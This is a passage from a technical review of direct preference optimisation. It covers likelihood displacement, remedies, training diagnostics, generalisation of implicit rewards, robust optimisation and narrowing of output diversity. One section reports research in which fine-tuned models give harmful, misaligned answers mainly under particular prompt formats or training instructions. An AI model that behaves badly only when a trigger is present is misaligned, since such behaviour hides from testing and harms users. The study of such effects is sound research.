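Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by filtering the data than by using the supervised term. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is wasteful, and most of the discarded pairs would probably be harmless in ordinary instruction training, where DPO often improves models despite displacement.

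Ren and Sutherland tried to reduce squeezing by fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses started out more likely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than an ordinary one fine-tuned only on the chosen responses, but after DPO it was better. However, the ordinary model was trained for the same number of epochs and may already have been past its peak performance. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and adjusts the optimiser to counter this.

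The squared loss in IPO is meant to stop the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses from growing without limit. Chi-squared preference optimisation, covered in the last section, also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that DPO and IPO regularise the policy only on recorded responses. Near the start of training, both losses contain a term proportional to $h^2$, where $h$ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference probability. If the responses came from the current policy, reducing this term would have the same effect on the policy as reducing the KL divergence. If they came from the reference model, the average of $h^2$ would be twice the variance of the log-ratio.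 A policy that made all those responses 100 times less likely would have a variance of zero, so this term wouldn't restrain it.

In a test with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two kinds of update pointed in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was high. At low $\beta$, they could point in opposing directions. Their remedy is to weight each pair by how much more or less likely its responses have become:

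$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

A cap on the weight is meant to stop a few pairs from dominating training. (The paper's formula has "max" where a cap needs "min".) After the changes in the opening example, the weight would be $e^{-23}$, or about one ten-billionth, so the pair would have almost no further influence on training. This stops training from lowering the probability of both responses indefinitely, but it also leaves little to raise the chosen response's probability again. Weighting also can't provide judgements on responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

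*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to each pair, the reference model's greedy response, which the model generates by picking the most likely token at every step. The loss penalises the policy for making this response likely, but only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

Greedy responses are a natural target, because squeezing moves probability towards the tokens that the model already favours. But Sun didn't measure these probabilities, so we don't know whether the method works by reducing squeezing. In the opening example, the chosen response starts out likelier than the rejected one, so the penalty would never apply, even as both fell. The greedy response may also be a good answer, and Sun says that future work should distinguish these cases. (Sun calls the method DPOP, which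 is also the name of Pal and colleagues' method.)

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term on the chosen response | Falling probability of the chosen response | Prevented the fall in refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment |
| Removing pairs with high CHES scores | Displacement from similar pairs | Raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term |
| SFT on both responses before DPO | Squeezing from unlikely rejected responses | After four epochs of DPO, beat the ordinary method 69% of the time with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude |
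| Squared loss (IPO) | Unlimited gaps from near-certain preferences | Little or no over-optimisation at 6.9B parameters, but displacement still occurred in one-token tests |
| Importance sampling | Regularisation that weakens as the policy moves | Nguyen and colleagues report less over-optimisation than with other regularised methods, especially at low $\beta$ |
| Penalty on the greedy response | Habits of the reference model that the pairs don't correct | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B |

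These results come from different models, datasets and judges, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. Sun's figures are also the best from a search over settings scored on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the reported gains.

### What to log during training

The usual training measurements can fail to show all these problems. Rafailov and colleagues compared the win rate with the training loss, and with how often the implicit reward ranked the chosen response first. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that arose only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore pick one whose win rate has already fallen well below its peak.

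More useful measurements are:

- **The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, recorded separately.** A growing margin looks the same whether the chosen response is rising or falling. Held-out pairs show whether the same thing happens beyond the training set.
- **The log-probability of the likeliest token at each position in a fixed set of responses.** If this rises while the probabilities of the chosen responses and their paraphrases fall, squeezing is a likely cause.
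- **The KL divergence, estimated on responses sampled from the current policy.** Log-ratios on recorded responses can miss a policy that has moved to something outside the dataset.
- **The quality of sampled responses to held-out prompts.** Quality can peak within the first quarter of an epoch, so testing has to start before then, and developers need to save checkpoints often enough to go back.
- **The length of sampled responses.** A judge that favours long answers can make a policy look better when it has only become wordier.
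- **The rate of any behaviour that training is supposed to change.** For safety training, this means sampling answers to unsafe prompts and counting refusals.

CHES scores can also flag risky pairs before training, at the cost of running the model over the dataset once.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is a reason to sample from the policy and read its outputs, but not enough reason to stop training, since it also happens in runs that are still improving. In the refusal experiment, the DPO loss kept improving while the models became more likely to comply with unsafe requests, and sampling their answers would have revealed the problem.

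## Does what is learned from a fixed dataset carry over to new prompts and new preferences?

What a model learns from a fixed dataset carries over only partly to new prompts and preferences. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models on one preference dataset at a time. The models correctly ranked about 77% of unseen pairs from the same dataset but only about 65% of pairs from other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Developers usually monitor training with held-out prompts from the training dataset, so testing on them can't detect this drop in accuracy.

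### Two judges trained on the same pairs

A DPO-trained policy can also rank two responses by comparing their implicit rewards. Some versions of iterated DPO label new data this way, which works only if the implicit reward is reliable on unfamiliar text.

Lin and colleagues trained both a DPO policy and a separate reward model on each of three datasets. People had judged the pairs in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 had judged those in UltraFeedback. They repeated this with three starting models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and tested each judge on its own dataset and on five others. These are the accuracies, averaged over the starting models:

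| Training data | Implicit reward, same dataset | Separate reward model, same dataset | Implicit reward, other datasets | Separate reward model, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Average | 76.7% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 66.3% |

The two reward models were equally good on data like their training data. On other datasets, the implicit reward model was 1 to 5 points less accurate than the other for all nine combinations of starting model and training data.

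That gap is real but small compared with the losses when the dataset changed, which were about 10 points for the separate reward models and about 13 for the implicit rewards. Some of this loss may come from differences in what the datasets' judges prefer, rather than from a failure to generalise. If two groups of judges agree on 75% of pairs, a perfect model of one group's preferences will score only 75% against the other's. The first group's labels don't show where the second group disagrees, so no training method can learn those differences from them.

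Lin and colleagues tested the kinds of shift separately. They changed the prompts by training Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on summaries of news articles. In a second test, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of harder ranking tests, compared with 56.3% for the separate reward model. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored lower, at 63.8% compared with 69.4%.

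The choice of judge also affected the policy. In two further rounds of iterated DPO, Gemma-2B wrote new responses and a judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model as judge, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues note that DPO policies matched or beat RLHF policies in the original DPO experiments, even on unfamiliar data, so the implicit reward's weaker results as a judge don't show that DPO policies write worse answers to unfamiliar prompts than RLHF policies do.

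### Why the implicit reward follows the wording

One proposed explanation is that DPO is harder because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, while a separate reward model only has to recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, even though the policy couldn't generate a single valid route.

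This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model. To give correct answers a reward lead of 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy needs to make them at most about 22,000 times as likely as they were under the reference model. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the policy will still almost never write one.

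Razin and colleagues instead blame the way each judge computes its score. A separate reward model calculates its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so they get similar scores. The implicit reward is a sum over the exact tokens in the response:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

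Raising the probability of the tokens in a chosen response lowers the probability of other tokens, including those a paraphrase would use, so a paraphrase of a good answer can lose reward. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also raise the probability of the tokens in its paraphrases, so a paraphrase of a bad answer can gain reward.

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and always marked agreement as better. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these training responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still preferred agreement every time, but the implicit reward preferred it only about 2% of the time. As in goal misgeneralisation, a feature other than the intended one fit the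 training data equally well.

They also prove a simple version of this result for one-token responses and hidden embeddings that stay fixed during training. Training then changes only the vectors of tokens that appear in the dataset. Any two tokens outside it have the same implicit reward, so ranking them by that reward is no better than chance. A separate reward model can rank such tokens correctly if their embeddings already reflect the relevant difference.

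The effect was less extreme on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained separate and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The separate reward models usually did better on both the original and the altered responses, but the implicit ones did as well or better on maths and code.

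That last result doesn't fit easily with the earlier one. Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning tests, which cover maths and code, while the separate reward model scored 83.0%. The two studies used different starting models and training settings, and either could explain the disagreement. The evidence that separate reward models generalize better is therefore stronger for new wording than for new subjects.

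### Longer answers

Length is another surface feature that a policy can learn in place of quality. If judges usually prefer the more thorough of two answers, and thorough answers are usually longer, the policy can fit many of the labels by writing more. It will then give long replies even to users who want quick ones.

The implicit reward depends directly on answer length because it adds up a term for every token. Suppose a policy's log-ratio averages 0.02 per token on two answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 400. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, even though their per-token averages are equal. If the average log-ratio is negative, as it can be after likelihood displacement, the longer answer gets the lower reward. A separate reward model doesn't sum per-token terms, but it can still learn to favour length from the labels.

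AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a first round of DPO on UltraFeedback raised Gemma-2B's length-controlled win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. If the correction works, longer answers can't account for that gain. But Lin and colleagues don't give the uncorrected win rates, so we can't compare the two gains to estimate how much of the uncorrected one came from length. Even that estimate could overstate the problem, since some answers are better because they include more.

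### Training for the worst plausible data

DPO minimises the average loss on the pairs it has. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions that developers consider plausible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta, z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a preference pair with its prompt and $\ell$ is the loss on it.

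Suppose 90% of an assistant's training prompts are about weekday dinners and 10% are about allergies. Policy A has a loss of 0.3 on dinners and 0.9 on allergies, and policy B has losses of 0.4 and 0.5:

| Share of allergy prompts | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in training) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 0.415 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Ordinary training picks A. Robust training also picks A if the developers allow the allergy share to reach 15%, but picks B if they allow 30%. The developers have to choose the size of the set by making a judgement about the future, because they can't determine it from the data.

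If the set is too large, a few mislabelled pairs can dominate training. When KL divergence defines the set, the worst-case distribution gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. At a typical setting, a pair with a loss of 3 gets about 12 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.5. Some pairs have high losses because they are hard, but others do because someone labelled them wrongly.

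*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with small classifiers that estimate how closely each response resembles the ones people prefer. Pairs whose responses don't resemble those count for less, even when their loss is high. But the classifiers learn from the chosen and rejected responses in the same dataset, so they could pick up the same shortcuts as the policy.

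On HH-RLHF, the method raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral-7B, and from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues' claim that it had the lowest loss rate of all the methods they compared is true only for Llama. With Mistral, Robust DPO, an earlier method designed for wrong labels, won more often (77.8%) and lost less often. Training and testing both used HH-RLHF, so the comparison provides little evidence about new prompts.

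Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow three parts of the data to shift, each with its own limit:

- **The mix of groups.** Training gives extra weight to the groups of prompts with the highest losses.
- **The prompts within a group.** The algorithm moves each prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent its tokens) a short distance in whichever direction raises the loss most, then trains on the result.
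- **The preferences.** Up to a share $\rho$ of the labels may be the wrong way round.

The last part has a simple solution. If $m$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, the worst-case loss on a pair is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho \max(m, 0),$$

which is smallest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is between 0 and one half. With $\rho = 0.05$, the best lead is about 2.9. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, this is the same as treating the recorded judgement as 95% certain, so a single judgement no longer calls for an infinite lead.

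Jian and Yang tested this on preference pairs built from Emotion, a public dataset of short texts. To create shifts, they changed the mix of six automatically identified groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and generated labels from a different blend of two reward functions. A fourth test combined all three. These are the average accuracies, with the shifted columns averaged over the four tests:

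| Starting model | DPO, unshifted | TPO, unshifted | DPO, shifted | TPO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86.9% | 87.0% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.6% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.2% | 90.6% | 84.0% | 89.2% |

TPO did better than DPO under shift and no worse on unshifted data. But with both Llama models, the gain was at least as large without a shift as with one, so for them TPO looks more like a generally better training method than a specific protection against shift. With the Qwen models, most of the gain appeared under shift.

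It is also unclear whether each component of the method handles the kind of shift it was designed for. When preferences shifted, the smallest Qwen model scored 85.0% with only the prompt component, 83.3% with only the preference component, and 82.9% with DPO.

Training for robustness can lower performance. Jian and Yang also tested WDPO, a 2025 method that sets one limit for the whole preference distribution. With the smallest Qwen model, WDPO gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points over DPO on the shifted tests but lost 2 points on the unshifted one. With Llama 3.2 1B, it did worse than DPO on all five tests. On six general benchmarks, the same Llama model averaged 28.3% with DPO and 28.8% with TPO, which took about 15 minutes longer to train on two H100 GPUs.

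TPO keeps the response pairs fixed because they are fixed in an offline dataset. It can therefore prepare a policy for different prompts or labels, but not for the responses the policy itself will start to write.

### Behaviour that depends on the prompt

A policy can also behave well on ordinary test prompts and badly on prompts that resemble part of its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned (for example, they gave harmful advice). The share rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template.

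Dubiński and colleagues then studied a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it. The aim is for the model to behave badly only when given that instruction. Their training data were obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, which the instruction presented as a game. They had five language models answer 5,062 questions. They then ranked the answers to each question by how likely the model they were about to train was to write them, and made five training sets, from the most likely answers to the least likely.

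After training on the most likely answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.2% of the time when the instruction was present. The rate rose to 8.7% with the fourth set, then fell slightly to 7.4% with the least likely answers. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% with the first set to 15.8% with the fourth. The more off-policy the data was, the more misbehaviour the instruction triggered, at least up to a point.

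The pattern was weaker or absent in other conditions:

- Without inoculation, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for all five sets and tended to fall slightly as the data became more off-policy. Qwen3-32B showed no clear trend.
- In two simpler comparisons, Qwen3-32B did about as badly after training on its own answers as on another model's (12.0% against 12.1%, and 15.1% against 16.1%).
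- When the training data were bad security advice, Qwen3-32B's rates were low either way, at 1.3% and 3.3%.

The five sets also differ in where their answers came from. The least likely answers came mostly from smaller models or models unlike the one being trained, so something other than their low likelihood may have contributed to the result.

The experiment used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs or reinforcement learning. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The experiment is a reason to test DPO policies on prompts that resemble their training data, particularly when another model wrote the responses, but it isn't evidence of what those tests would find.

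### What tests built from public datasets miss

Most of these shifts come from swapping or editing public datasets, which overlap. Nectar, one of Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar test sets, takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two of the datasets they trained on. GPT-4 judged the responses in both Nectar and UltraFeedback, so models trained on UltraFeedback were tested against the same judge's preferences. Performance could therefore drop more on truly unfamiliar data than it did in these tests.

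The edited datasets are even narrower. Replacing words with synonyms changes a prompt's wording but not what the user wants. A new blend of two reward functions ranks every pair consistently, while real users disagree with one another, change their minds, and make requests mid-conversation that no dataset covers.

Nearly all the tests also measure how well a model ranks responses that someone else supplied, and the Hamiltonian-cycle policy could rank them almost perfectly without being able to write a valid answer. To find out how well an offline-trained policy performs in use, developers would need to sample its own answers to recent prompts from real users and ask those users to judge them.

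## Does preference training narrow a model's range of answers, and is offline data the cause?

Preference training usually narrows a model's range of answers, but offline data don't seem to be the main cause. Narrowing also occurs when a model trains on responses it generates during training, and much of it can happen during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins. Common measures of variety can give different estimates of how large the loss is.

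### How to measure variety

The simplest way to measure the diversity of a model's answers is to sample several answers to one prompt and calculate what share of the word sequences of a given length (n-grams) are distinct. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length. Researchers also convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distance between pairs of answers.

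Entropy is useful when answers fall into categories. If a share $p_k$ of the answers belongs to category $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of categories. A model that gives three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has an effective number of 2.8. With shares of 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 1.1. Sorting the answers by meaning first stops paraphrases from counting as different.

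Suppose someone asks two models, twice each, whether to rent or buy a home. The first model replies "Buy a home soon" and "Purchasing property quickly makes sense". These replies give the same advice, but they share no two-word sequences, so 100% of their sequences are distinct. The second model replies "You should buy now" and "You should rent now". These replies contradict each other, but only 83% of their two-word sequences are distinct.

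The same disagreement shows up in practice. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the base version of Olmo 3, an openly released model, with a version trained to reason. On story prompts, the trained model's wording was more varied (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories were more similar (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

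Variety across prompts is a separate question. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a question could still answer different questions very differently, or it could write about every subject in one recognisable style.

### Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled comparison of SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which samples 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but leaves the SFT model unchanged, which helps to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

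They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. For general instruction following, they used existing models built on the same base. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers, both on prompts similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones.

Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarisation, and RLHF beat SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. RLHF did best at following instructions. Its advantage in generalisation was clearest on multi-step requests, the hardest shift they tested.

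GPT-4, the judge, may have overestimated RLHF's lead over SFT on news articles. When Kirk and colleagues checked it against human labellers, GPT-4 gave RLHF a win rate of 24% and SFT 8%, while the labellers gave both 30%.

The variety measurements used 16 sampled summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Across posts, the gap between RLHF and SFT was much smaller, and best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as SFT summaries, or more varied, in wording and meaning. Selecting answers with a reward model therefore can't by itself explain RLHF's loss of variety across posts.

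These results cover only summaries. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in initial tests on instruction following, and they suspect this is because their measures suit short outputs.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 towards 1.0 to recover variety generally made the summaries worse and less varied. If training maximised the RLHF objective exactly, a larger penalty would bring the policy closer to the SFT model, which is more varied. Something about the actual training must therefore have caused the result, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

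Kirk and colleagues didn't test DPO. But their SFT model learned from a fixed set of responses, while their RLHF policy trained on responses it had just written, and the RLHF policy lost more variety. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrowing comes from training on old responses. (The reward model did learn from fixed pairs.)

### Do current models all answer alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model and compared the answers' embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Average similarity within one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the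 same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. Jiang and colleagues describe this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline by comparing answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same prompt in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. That leaves some similarity to explain, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

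The models' metaphors for time did lack variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of a sample of the original study's answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers to these prompts would be. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

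Neither study can tell us whether preference training caused the similarity, because both tested finished models. Olmo 3 is more informative, since its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. This is the share of the base model's embedding distance that remained on average:

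| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in SFT and only a little more in DPO. The Instruct model lost 23 points in DPO. RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, lost little, but they also improved less. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the Think and Instruct models.

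An earlier model in the same family, OLMo-2-7B, shows a steadier decline. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety by how surprising each new answer is once a language model has seen the previous ones. By this measure, variety fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning. The researchers had preregistered all three comparisons.

Preference training can also make different models more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that it made text from models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines more similar in meaning but increased some differences in form.

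Narrowing isn't inevitable, at least in supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' answers varied more than the target data, and fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety.

### Small differences in reward

Casper and colleagues attributed mode collapse partly to the reinforcement learning objective. Under that objective, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so even a small lead in reward can matter a great deal when $\beta$ is low. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.0, response B has a reward of 0.9, and the reference model writes them equally often:

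| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward lead of 0.1 for A means that raters would choose A over B only 52.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, even that slight preference is enough to make the trained language model almost never produce B.

Reward models are also least reliable on near-ties. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of many answers and pairs of answers. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality. A lead of 0.1 could therefore be an error, and a low $\beta$ would magnify it just as much as a real difference.

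DPO and RLHF have the same best policy for a given reward, so this cause applies to both, whether the data are offline or online, but neither method necessarily reaches that policy. The reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 Think had no KL penalty, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$, yet average variety rose slightly. One possible reason is that its rewards came from automatic checks. If every correct answer gets the same score, the exponential doesn't favor one over another, and the best policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model.

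### A taste for familiar text

When answers are equally good, raters may still prefer the more familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

leaving out a noise term. The reference model stands in for familiarity, because it gives conventional text a higher probability. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

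$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference model's distribution. If two jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 60% and 40% of the time, then $\gamma = 5$ changes the shares to 88% and 12%.

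A test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response that had the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

This is good evidence that raters favour more probable text, but not that they favour it because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and base models may give clearer writing a higher probability.

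The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Verbalized Sampling* reports fitting $\alpha$ to log-likelihoods per token, but the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole response. If those are averages per token, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 is equivalent to 0.0057 when applied to the total log-probability of a 100-token response. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would then be about 1.06, which barely changes the model, instead of 6.7, which would make it very repetitive.

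Fresh data wouldn't remove this bias if the same kinds of raters judged it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* says such effects also persist as the amount of preference data grows.

### When the majority takes everything

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer direct advice and 40% prefer a gentler reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direct style's reward is higher by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference model writes both styles equally often, the best policy gives the direct style 60% of the probability when $\beta = 1$, matching the raters, but 98% when $\beta = 0.1$.

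Even $\beta = 1$ doesn't guarantee that the policy's mix of styles matches people's preferences. If the reference model already uses the direct style 60% of the time, the best policy uses it 69% of the time, because it multiplies the reference model's odds of using that style by the odds that people prefer it.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), by Xiao and colleagues, calls the extreme case preference collapse and traces it to the KL penalty. The paper proposes a different regulariser, designed to make the policy match the preferences. As a simple illustration of matching, rewarding the policy for its own entropy, with no reference model, makes the best policy proportional to $e^{r}$, which restores the 60–40 split in this example.

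Preference collapse can happen even when the judge is unbiased and the data keeps being updated. If the same people judged new replies every day, 60% would still prefer directness, and a low $\beta$ would still nearly eliminate the gentler style.

Measurements of finished models can't easily separate preference collapse from other causes of lost variety. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to SFT on answers from just two other models, although it looks like a loss of minority opinions.

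### What does the fixed dataset add?

A fixed dataset could still make narrowing worse. If each pair of responses is judged only once, a 60–40 preference can look certain. Training against rejected responses that the model was already unlikely to give can also cause squeezing, in which probability shifts to the response the model already favours. If developers never sample from the policy during training, they won't see that an acceptable answer has disappeared, so they can't collect judgements to restore it.

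However, training on fixed data doesn't determine how much variety is lost. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think both went through offline DPO, which removed about 37% of the variety Instruct had after SFT but only about 11% of what Think had. The two versions used different preference data and started from different SFT models, and either difference could explain the gap.

The SFT results suggest that the loss of variety depends on where the responses come from. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, and after training on it the model retained only 38% of the base model's variety. Developers then trained that model on data from more sources to build Instruct, and variety rose to 62%. Both datasets were fixed, so switching to a broader dataset can recover some variety without online training, though the additional training itself may also have contributed.

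A direct test would compare offline DPO with online reinforcement learning, starting from the same SFT model and using the same prompts and judge. None of these studies did this. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning came after DPO and used different data and rewards, so Instruct's 23-point loss during DPO and 5-point loss during reinforcement learning don't show which method narrows a model more.

Earlier work doesn't settle the question either. Karouzos and colleagues cite three studies that each attribute the narrowing to a different training stage: SFT for reasoning, DPO for narratives, and the reward-based step for creative tasks. Each may be right about its own models and tasks.

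### When is narrowing a fault?

If a question has one correct answer, a model should usually give it every time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of single attempts and Olmo 3 Think on 93%. Some of the lost variety therefore consisted of wrong answers.

To estimate how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, about 38% of the fall remained when they counted only correct programs. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, 83% remained. Training had mostly removed failures on the programming tasks, but on IFEval it had also removed many acceptable answers.

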